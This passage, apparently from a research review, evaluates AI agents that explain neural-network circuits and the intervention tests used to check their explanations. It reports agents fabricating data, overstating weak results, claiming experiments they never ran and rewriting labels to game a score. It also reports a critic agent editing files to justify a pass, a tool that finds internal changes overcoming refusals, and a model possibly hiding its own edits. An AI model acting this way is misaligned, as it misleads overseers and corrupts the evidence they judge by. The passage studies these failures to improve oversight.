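The three proprietary models rarely went beyond their observations when they proposed a hypothesis (first row). Their plans for testing hypotheses were weaker (second row), which matters because a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong. Human raters scored these two rows on only 17 components. The two people who rated the plans often disagreed, so small differences in the second row mean little.

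The scores for component type are less impressive than they look. There are five types, two for attention heads and three for MLPs, and an agent that ran no experiments would be right 64% of the time if it called every attention head an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper".

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini, because its code failed so often. HyVE allows five attempts to run code at each stage. If each attempt failed independently 48% of the time, all five would fail less than 3% of the time, so the failures probably cluster. For example, the agent may get the shape of a matrix wrong and repeat the mistake each time it rewrites the code.

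### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

The gap between task and component scores seen with Gemini also appears with GPT-5.4 and Claude. It arises partly because a component description can earn half credit, while a task description is marked either right or wrong. An average component score of 0.59 could mean that every component description was at least partly right, and a partly right description may be enough to identify the task. For example, the agent that misdescribed the attention head still correctly identified it as computing a running fraction.

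HyVE is also instructed to use both the examples and the mechanisms in its final summary, and to give priority to the examples if they conflict. It can therefore name the task correctly without correcting the component description that caused the conflict. This rule is reasonable when the goal is to name the task, but it would not help with the coding model, because concealment and oversight both fit the conversation.

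The same instructions state that all the components "have been validated and classified". They don't mention components for which HyVE never found a supported hypothesis, so the summary could present a tentative explanation as established.

The researchers removed stages of the loop to measure each one's contribution. Without the observation stage, task accuracy fell from 83% to 73% with Gemini and from 75% to 57% with Claude. Without the testing stage, it fell to 69% with Gemini and 65% with Claude. The examples were still available in both cases, so the Gemini and Claude agents were learning something from the circuits. With GPT-5.4, accuracy fell by only three or four points, about as much as it varied between repeated runs.

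The testing stage improved the component descriptions by only 0.01 to 0.07, which is probably the best available estimate of how much an agent's experiments improve on its first guesses. The gain may be this small because so many of the plans could not have exposed a wrong hypothesis.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model but free to choose its own method. It ran a causal test in 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer. It named the task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but its component descriptions were worse. A developer who checked only whether the agent had named the task correctly would not have noticed that about half of its explanations lacked a causal test.

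### A circuit in an ordinary model

The researchers then tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They selected ten components, including four that seem important but can be removed with little or no effect. For example, the output of one late MLP points strongly towards the right answer, yet removing that MLP lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. The researchers ran their own interventions on 99 prompts to establish each component's correct role.

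| Model | Correct descriptions | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small circuits but did worst here, because it often treated a signal correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to the kind of model a developer wants to understand.

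HyVE's analysis of one attention head shows how a good test can correct a mistake. Running on Claude, HyVE first proposed that the head was the main route by which the third number reaches the end of the prompt. It predicted that removing the head would reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not fall. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two stronger heads that carry the same number, and accuracy fell. The researchers' own measurements are consistent with this result. Accuracy is 41% with the two stronger heads removed and 12% with the backup removed as well.

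In this case HyVE corrected its own hypothesis. The researchers had given it the right components to study, so the experiment didn't test whether it would detect a missing component or a wrong label from an earlier step.

### Revising a label for the worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to correct mistakes in automated feature labels. They examined 50 labels from Delphi, a widely used labelling program, and judged that 19 failed, mostly because they were too broad or too narrow, or overlooked the feature's effect on the output. The agent could test a label on new sentences, including ones designed to prove the label wrong, and amplify or suppress the feature.

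The agent corrected some earlier errors. For example, it found that a feature Delphi had labelled as responding to the word "on" really responded to nouns related to television. But across 27 features, its labels scored slightly lower on average than Delphi's (81.6% compared with 83.8%). In several runs, the agent reached a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. In another run, it tested four theories and then rewrote its label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without further investigation.

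The scoring rule probably encouraged this. Human experts wrote more careful labels that covered a feature's weaker activations and its effects, but these labels scored only 67.6% on average because the scoring model had trouble applying the qualifications. The agent seldom used its tool for studying a feature's effects, which did not raise its score. It also lost track of early findings during long runs. Giving it a way to save notes, and having it reread them before writing the final label, consistently improved the results.

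### Published circuits and remembered answers

An agent may also know the answer before it starts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested whether an agent could reproduce human researchers' published explanations of six circuits, the largest of which had 64 attention heads. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and made about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Both methods came fairly close to the human explanations, and letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve the results.

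The best-known of the six circuits is the one GPT-2 uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any data, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the circuit, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, also seemed to have learned the published result.

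To find out whether the agent was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × true result + α × scrambled result.

The agent's accuracy fell little until α passed 0.7 and then fell substantially, so it did need the evidence. Below that level, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may still have been able to see the pattern. For example, if a head puts 90% of its attention on "Mary" and its equivalents in other prompts, scrambling at α = 0.7 shrinks this peak to about 27% and creates a false peak of about 63% elsewhere. An agent that compares ten prompts can still find the true peak if the false one falls in a different place each time. Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help to separate the two explanations.

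The human explanations were not always right either. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia 160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label might still fit the narrower set of prompts it was written for. In another circuit, several heads did not consistently behave as the original paper had described. These cases are some of the best evidence that an agent can correct an earlier claim, but a test that scores agents on agreement with the published account would count the corrections as mistakes.

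Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanation. They swap the weights of two attention heads and record how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. On all five circuits they tested, the human groups of heads were more coherent than the agent's groups were on average, though the agent's were better than random ones.

The way the agent groups components may be part of the reason. It studies each component separately, and Claude then forms the groups using the written descriptions and the evidence attached to them, without running further experiments. If two descriptions conflict, Claude can reword them or regroup the components, but it can't check which description is right. The new measure would not catch every such mistake, because it tests only whether heads belong together, not whether the agent described them correctly.

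### Optimistic reports and agents that check them

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) reports that the agents the interpretability company used over several months were biased towards optimism. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data and plot the trend it expected. An agent might also describe a mediocre result as "meaningful signal", or highlight the one input in a hundred that worked. Some accepted a perfect score that came from a bug. Goodfire attributes this to research having no equivalent of software tests to show when an experiment is complete or whether its result is right.

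Goodfire recommends adding a second agent as a critic, and cites a case where GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. It also suggests running several agents on the same question and treating agreement as a kind of replication. But agents that use the same model or dictionary may make the same mistakes.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough critic called MechEvalAgent. It reads the plan, code and report of an interpretability project, reruns the experiments, and checks whether the findings hold for new data or another model. The researchers tested it on 30 projects. Agents had done 20 of them, half replicating published work and half exploring open questions, and people had done the other ten. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, along with 51 that they had missed.

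Some of the problems were serious. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important even though removing it did less damage than removing random components. In a third project, the agent calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score on the full data was higher, 0.72 instead of 0.66, so an undisclosed shortcut doesn't always inflate the result.

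MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of its checks. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report. This drop matters because a circuit analysis agent may report an experiment it never ran. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, mentions agents that claimed to have removed components from a model when their code showed they had not.

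The overlap between the problems found by MechEvalAgent and by the human reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. MechEvalAgent found 118 problems, the reviewers found 87, and 67 were in both sets. If all of these were real and each side missed problems independently, there would be about 118 × 87 / 67 ≈ 153 in total. Together they found 138, which would leave about 15 undiscovered. That number would be higher if people and agents tend to overlook the same problems.

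However, some of the 51 extra problems may be false alarms. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project and marked a check as failed if any run did, so it had more chances to report a problem. The human reviewers rated the agent's judgements highly, but they were among the paper's authors, and only one person reviewed each project. They also found 20 problems that the agent had missed.

The critic was also sometimes too optimistic. In early runs, it occasionally edited a project's files to justify a passing mark, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues nearly eliminated this with stricter prompts and also restricted the critic's access to the files. An agent that reviews circuit analyses would need similar limits, because it could otherwise alter the evidence it is supposed to judge.

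### An agent that reads attribution graphs

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that works directly with attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues' pipeline describes the groups in a graph, whereas Circuit Oracle takes a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and follows the edges from node to node to find an answer. For some tasks, it can also amplify or suppress features.

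On three safety-related tasks, Circuit Oracle did as well as or better than methods that were designed for each task and do not use the graph. The tasks were to detect irrelevant features that a probe relied on, to uncover information that a model had been trained not to reveal, and to use the graph to find internal changes that overcome a model's refusals.

These results suggest that an agent can extract useful information from an attribution graph despite its errors. They don't establish that its explanations are correct, because researchers can check each task's result without knowing the mechanism. In the second task, for example, one well-labelled feature might reveal the hidden knowledge even if the agent misunderstood every other node. The agent can still be useful for finding leads to follow up, but a developer deciding whether the coding model meant to hide its edit would have no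 such result to check the explanation against.

### Planting errors for the agent to find

Inserting wrong labels, as proposed earlier, would also measure how well an agent corrects them. The nearest existing experiment is in biology. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents answered questions about cell and gene data before and after the researchers altered it. Shuffling and renaming the data left 98% of answers unchanged, the same as rerunning the agent on the original data. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents often noticed that something was missing and gave the same answer anyway.

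Many runs also kept their original answer when the researchers reversed the evidence. A scientist might sensibly distrust data that contradict established biology, but most of these runs never mentioned a conflict. A similar test of circuit analysis should therefore record separately whether the agent notices a planted error and whether it changes the account.

Researchers could use HyVE's 84 circuits for this. They could give an agent a finished analysis of each circuit to review, with one component description replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as the claim that the attention head favours the x positions. The analyses would then contain 84 wrong descriptions and 79 right ones, so one experiment could estimate how often the agent corrects errors and how often it introduces them. If the agent's true rates were 30% for correcting errors and 10% for introducing them, the estimates would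 typically be off by about five and three percentage points, respectively, due to chance. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that corrects most planted errors from one that corrects few.

A second agent should review the same analyses using only the examples of inputs and outputs, with no access to the transformer. If both agents corrected an error, that correction would not be evidence that experiments on the circuit helped. Some runs should contain no planted errors, in case agents revise too much when they know they are reviewing someone else's work.

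Researchers could then plant other kinds of error, such as removing a component from the circuit or reversing the sign of a connection. An agent that tests each description it receives might catch most of the wrong ones but never notice a missing component. If so, having agents review the coding model's graph could improve its labels, but researchers would need another way to check whether the dictionary had a feature for the user's objection.

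## Can interventions on the model expose accumulated error?

An experiment on the original model can test the finished account as a whole, while an agent that reviews labels and graphs has to find each mistake separately. If the account implies that suppressing certain features will change the model's answer in a certain way, researchers can suppress them and check whether the answer changes that way. They don't need to know the error rates of the dictionary, the labels or the pruning, or whether errors at those steps tend to coincide.

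When an explanation of a circuit fails an intervention test, the result doesn't show which step of the analysis went wrong. Passing the test is informative only to the extent that a wrong explanation would have failed it, which depends on what the researchers change in the model and what they compare.

### Changing a group of features

Replacing Texas features with California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". This was a demanding test because thousands of other tokens were possible, and random disruption would hardly ever produce the capital of the right state.

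Suppression alone is usually a weaker test because many different accounts imply that the original answer will become less probable. The absorbed "short" feature was one example.

An intervention can produce even a specific result through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute that began when Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate "dormant pathways". As an invented example, suppose a model's activity includes two numbers, x and y. The first, x, is 1 on Texas prompts and −1 on California prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second, y, affects the answer but is 0 on all ordinary prompts. An experimenter takes the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which points equally along both, and replaces the Texas prompt's component along v with the California prompt's.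 This changes y from 0 to about −1, so the intervention can change the answer through y even though y is inactive on ordinary prompts.

| | (x, y) | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| Texas prompt | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| California prompt | (−1, 0) | −0.71 |
| Texas prompt after the swap | (1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1) | −0.71 |

If a negative y favours "Sacramento", the model now gives the predicted answer. But y was 0 on both original prompts, so y can't be how the model normally tells the states apart. The experimenter could detect this problem by checking whether y ever reaches −1 on ordinary text.

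Defenders of the criticized method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating what an explanation is for would resolve the dispute. Prediction and control would be enough for a developer who only wants to stop the coding model from hiding its edits, but not for one who wants to know whether the model hid this edit on purpose, since the intervention might work either way.

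### Replacing everything outside the circuit

To measure circuit faithfulness, researchers replace everything outside a circuit, usually one made of attention heads and MLP layers, and compare the output with the intact model's. Geng and colleagues define the score as the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

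F(S) = −(average over prompts of D), where D = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ).

Here p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability that circuit S gives to it, and the sum covers all tokens. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches have negative scores. Suppose that only two answers are possible:

| Intact model | Circuit | Divergence D | Same top answer? |
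|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 70% / 30% | 0.20 | Yes |
| 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% | 0.003 | No |

A circuit can therefore change the model's answer at almost no cost to its score, or keep the answer and lose much more.

Researchers also have to choose what to put in place of the missing signals. They can use activations from a related prompt, such as one with different names (resampling), an average over many prompts, or zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices and find that the scores are sensitive to them. Their main case is the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable choices, the figure could rise above 100% or fall below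 0%.

Even the order of averaging mattered. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives a recovery of 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Averaging the two recovery percentages (75% and 200%) instead gives 138%.

Some of these differences arise because the interventions measure different things. Miller and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that computes the running fraction of x tokens. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Resampling leaves this information intact, while zeroing destroys it, so the connection belongs in the circuit under zeroing but not under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same standard to find the circuit and to define the right answer,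 all three discovery methods they tested recovered it perfectly. An agent's report should therefore state what the agent replaced and with what, because the score has no clear meaning otherwise.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The strict versions test whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt, whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its original performance, and whether every edge in the circuit matters more than an edge added at random. Two circuits built into models by design passed all three tests. The circuit for Mary and John failed all three, as did one for "Greater-Than", a task in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

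Shi and colleagues found that these two circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But the researchers could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the other circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. A circuit can therefore clearly outperform random circuits and still contain many parts that an explanation doesn't need.

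Shi and colleagues also found that the damage from removing a circuit is a poor measure of its quality. When they used signals from prompts with altered key words, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model.

Checks like these matter more when an agent searches for high-scoring circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to prune GPT-2's connections, rewarding it for a small circuit as long as faithfulness stayed near a target. To see whether the agent was exploiting the reward, Khadka checked that its circuits contained the components named in published work, that removing them destroyed the behaviour, and that random circuits of equal size did not work. For a simple logic task, the agent's first circuit had 1,175 edges and did well on all three checks. After a little more training, the agent found a 290-edge circuit that scored higher (0.92 instead of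 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The checks on the first circuit had not revealed that a much smaller one would do better.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, directly tests what an account claims each part of the circuit represents, which neither of the previous procedures does. Researchers replace a part's activity with its activity on another input that the account treats as equivalent for that part. They can use a randomly chosen input for anything the account treats as irrelevant. If the account is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

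In the Dallas example, the account implies that only the state matters at the middle step, so replacing the activity there with activity from a prompt about Houston should preserve the answer. If the "Texas" features really represented Dallas, this replacement would damage the answer and expose the wrong label. An account that omitted the direct path from Dallas to Austin would also do badly. Researchers would treat that path as irrelevant and might replace its activity with activity from a prompt about Oakland, removing whatever support for "Austin" the path normally provides.

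This makes causal scrubbing the most thorough of the three procedures, but it also requires the most computation. A full version treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer had just one component, which a path could either use or skip, a 12-layer model would have 4,096 paths and a 48-layer model about 280 trillion. Miller and colleagues left such experiments out of their study.

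Causal scrubbing also favours vague accounts. An account that treats every detail of the prompt as relevant to every component allows no replacements, so it passes perfectly. Researchers therefore need to report both how much the account allowed them to replace and how well the model performed afterwards.

### Backup components

Models often have backup components, which can hide the importance of the components they replace. In the circuit for Mary and John, some attention heads stay largely inactive until researchers remove the heads that normally supply the name. If an account of the circuit wrongly leaves out one of these main heads, the omission appears justified, because removing that head from the model changes little when a backup takes over.

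In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same task and identified three edges that form a chain from the input, through the first MLP layer and a late attention head, to the output. They removed the edges from the full model in every combination and counted how often the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
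| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Anyone who tested the edges one at a time would conclude that none mattered. This is surprising because removing one link should break the chain. The remaining two edges presumably also carry information along other routes. Researchers can try every combination of three edges, but 20 edges have more than a million combinations.

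### Different circuits that pass the same test

An account can also pass because the test can't distinguish it from other accounts. Méloux and colleagues measured this problem in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that gave the right answer on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical operations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

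Interventions also supported more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR, matched their steps to groups of neurons, and tested whether swapping internal values had the effect that each algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once generally had fewer.

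XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added, so any test of it can do little to distinguish rival explanations. A language model accepts far more inputs, which should let researchers rule out many rival explanations, but only if they test enough of those inputs.

Chen and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 for the task with Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each picked the right name every time when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. In 20 such searches, the circuits averaged about 930 edges but had only 11 in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task, rather than the only one. They think the alternatives, unlike backups, are active in normal use.

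The paper's figures cast some doubt on how independent the two circuits are. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The two circuits also share 96 edges, about twice as many as two random circuits of these sizes would.

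The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues, using a different search method, compared circuits trained to give the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every token. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34% under the stricter requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching every token makes the method look more stable than it is. Alternatively, requiring a more detailed prediction may rule out more of the wrong circuits, which would make it a better test.

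Two other papers extend and qualify the finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether circuits made of features behave the same way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

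Rival circuits are harmless if they lead to the same explanation. For example, two circuits with different edges might both find the repeated name and output the other name. For the coding model, the danger is that two circuits both pass the intervention tests when one suggests concealment and the other suggests a preference for short summaries.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues tested whether comparing the faithfulness of two circuits even shows which one is better. They used four tasks in trained language models, including the two described above, and ten tasks in artificial models with known mechanisms. They compared only circuits of equal size, so a circuit could not score higher just by having more edges.

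Each circuit's faithfulness score was calculated on 100 prompts. Another 100 were used to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model (or, for Greater-Than, a valid year). A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better score did worse on this second measure. If the score were unrelated to the second measure, it would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if there were ties.

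The circuits came from four automated discovery methods. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the trained language models. For resampling, it also gives the average loss on the second measure when the score picked the worse circuit.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Average loss | Mean replacement | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
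| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The losses under resampling were small. Each of the 100 test prompts had three replacement prompts, so a task with one answer per prompt yields 300 answers, and a one-point loss is a difference of three answers. Two circuits that differ by so little would often have the same account.

Losses were larger when Geng and colleagues swapped edges in published circuits for edges from elsewhere in the model. On Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling but 53.4% under zeroing, which is no better than chance. The average loss in the zeroing cases was 25.5 points. But zeroing did better than mean replacement when they compared the published circuit for Mary and John with its edited versions. The score misranked 3.9% of those pairs under zeroing and 33.9% under mean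 replacement.

Using another score reduced the error rate only slightly. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs from the discovery methods, compared with 16.4% for a score based on differences in logits and 17.6% for one based on differences in probabilities. An agent that reported all three scores would often repeat the same mistake.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, the altered inputs that a circuit receives during the test. To check this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the better circuit led by at least half a point and the misranking held on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.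 They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, they needed to restore only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically those leading into a single component.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores better, but weaker evidence that distortion is the main cause of misranking in general. The researchers chose the cases and had many attempts at each, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not have computed itself. It would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

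The second measure has a similar weakness. The researchers calculated it under resampling too, so it doesn't show how the circuit behaves in an undisturbed model. This may exaggerate the faults of zeroing, since the score and the measure it is checked against then use different replacements. Under resampling, some misranking may arise simply because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers, as in the example with two possible answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

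The comparison is firmer in the artificial models because their mechanisms are known. Under zeroing, an edited circuit sometimes scored higher than the true one despite performing far worse, by 61 points on average in the misranked pairs for one task. Under resampling, an edited circuit scored higher than the true one in at most 9.3% of pairs for any task, with average performance losses of about a third of a point or less. Resampling therefore looks much safer than zeroing for comparing an edited circuit with the true mechanism, at least in small models.

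### The same task in different words

A test can also succeed on the prompts an agent chose and fail on others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In one task, GPT-2 had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The books on the table". The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

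In one case, a circuit encouraged plural verbs on one prompt but singular verbs when the researchers applied the same kind of change to another prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Models trained to have few active connections did not clearly solve the problem, because their circuits overlapped more for unrelated tasks as well as for different templates.

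The study is more reassuring about the large differences between individual prompts that Miller and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − (effect in the circuit / effect in the full model)|,

where the effect is how much the model's preference changes when researchers switch from one version of a prompt to another. If the effect is 0.01 in the full model and 0.21 in the circuit, U is 20. If it is 0.80 in the full model and 0.50 in the circuit, U is only 0.375, although the gap between circuit and model is larger (0.30 instead of 0.20). Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from dividing by a small effect in this way, and they consider this variation largely benign.

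For an account of a single output, researchers should therefore report the gap as well as the ratio, and test the account on several phrasings of the request. Suppressing the features for the user's objection might make the coding model mention its edit in one conversation but have no effect when the user words the request differently. The account may then be right about the first conversation but useless for predicting the second.

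### Which errors each test can detect

The tests complement each other because they are sensitive to different errors. The table shows which errors each test should detect in principle. The last column covers a simpler test, in which researchers use the account to predict the model's answers to new prompts without intervening on the model.

| Earlier error | Changing a feature group | Replacing everything outside the circuit | Causal scrubbing | Predicting answers to new prompts |
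|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Yes, if the label implies a different output | No, because the test doesn't use labels | Yes | Yes, if the prompts separate the two meanings |
| No feature for a concept | Rarely, because there is no feature to change | Yes, if researchers also replace the error nodes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the concept varies between prompts |
| Replacement model uses different steps | Sometimes, if the effects differ from those predicted | No, if the outputs still match | Yes, if the test uses the original model's activations | Sometimes |
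| Unexplained attention | Only if attention can change during the test | Only if attention can change | Only if attention can change | Yes, if it affects the answers |
| An important path pruned away | Rarely | Yes, unless the other paths are enough | Yes, unless the other paths are enough | Yes, if the path decides some answers |
| Unnecessary part included | Only if researchers change that part alone | No | No | Rarely |

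A circuit can score very well when everything outside it is replaced, even if all its labels are wrong. This test is a poor way to check an account of the model's goals, which depends heavily on the labels. An agent that reports only circuit faithfulness has tested where the computation happens but not whether the labels are correct.

### A test that could settle the dispute

Defenders and critics of testing could agree on an experiment in advance. An agent would first write its account and state how likely it considers each outcome of a set of experiments. Other people or agents would write rival accounts of the same output and do the same. Only then would anyone run the experiments, using prompts that none of them had seen. For the coding model, the most useful experiments would be those on which the rival accounts disagree:

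| Experiment | Concealment | Preference for short summaries | Model never attended to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the features for the user's objection | Mentions the edit more often | Little change | Little change |
| Allow a summary twice as long | Little change | Mentions the edit more often | Little change |
| Make the model attend to the edited lines | Little change | Little change | Mentions the edit more often |

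Numerical forecasts make it possible to compare the accounts even when none is perfect. Suppose one account gives each of 20 predicted results a probability of 80%, while its rival gives each 50%. If 16 of the results occur, the evidence favours the first account by a factor of

(0.8 / 0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 47.

If only 12 occur, the result favours the rival by a factor of about 5, even though the first account was right more often than not. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, so 20 slightly different versions of one conversation would not be enough. One of the rivals should come from an agent that has seen only the conversation, to show whether the circuit analysis adds anything.

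Researchers could measure how often wrong accounts pass by repeating the exercise on the 84 small transformers with known circuits, comparing each correct account with the most persuasive wrong one that an agent can produce after many attempts. With 84 wrong accounts, the estimated pass rate would typically be within about three percentage points of the true rate if that rate were 10%, and within five or six points if it were 50%. Either estimate would be precise enough to distinguish a strict test from a lenient one.

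The same experiment could show whether the critics of the foundations are right about the cause. Researchers would train a dictionary for each transformer and run two sets of tests. One would change the dictionary's features, and the other would change only the prompts or copy whole activations from one prompt to another. If wrong accounts often passed the first set but failed the second, the use of the dictionary would be letting them pass, and agents should test their accounts without it. If wrong accounts often passed both, avoiding the dictionary would not be enough, and the predictions would need to be more specific.

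## Can graphs of single prompts support claims about a model's goals?

If the agent's report on the coding model passes every intervention test, the developer knows why the model left one edit out of one summary. But the decision to release the model depends on whether it tends to hide things from users and whether it has other aims that nobody has noticed. Many graphs, combined with successful predictions about new situations, could support a claim that the model tends to hide things, but they would be much weaker evidence that it has no other aims.

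### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Example for the coding model | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A feature for the user's objection helped keep the edit out of this summary | – |
| Mechanism | The same features keep such edits out of summaries whenever the model has changed a test | The pattern recurs on other prompts of this kind |
| Aim | The model hides whatever users would object to, in code, emails and research | Different means lead to the same end, including in situations that nobody has traced |
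| No other aim | The model has no further aim that would worry the developer | Everything else is absent |

A single graph traces one output on one prompt, so it can support only a claim about what contributed to that output. A claim about the model's mechanism needs evidence from other prompts. A claim about its aim needs more than a recurring mechanism, because a model could hide one thing by leaving it out and another by writing a misleading comment, using few of the same features. A claim that the model has no other aim is hard to support, because the features involved in another aim may have been inactive on every prompt anyone traced.

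Even inferring a mechanism from contributions is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and give this as an example of feature splitting. An analyst who looks for the same features on several prompts may therefore miss a mechanism that the prompts share. An analyst can also assume that a mechanism applies more widely than it does, as with the "previous-token head" whose label fitted only 42% of ordinary passages.

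A graph can still suggest a mechanism that researchers then confirm on other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate, by 5, and mentioned that the user had got 4 as the answer. In the graph, the model worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a similar problem that it could solve, the suggestion didn't change its answer.

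This supports a claim about how the model handles suggested answers to problems it can't solve, but it doesn't establish that the model aims to please users. Because attention was frozen, the graph couldn't show why the model used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand, which an auditor looking for an unknown aim would not have.

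### What a goal could be inside a model

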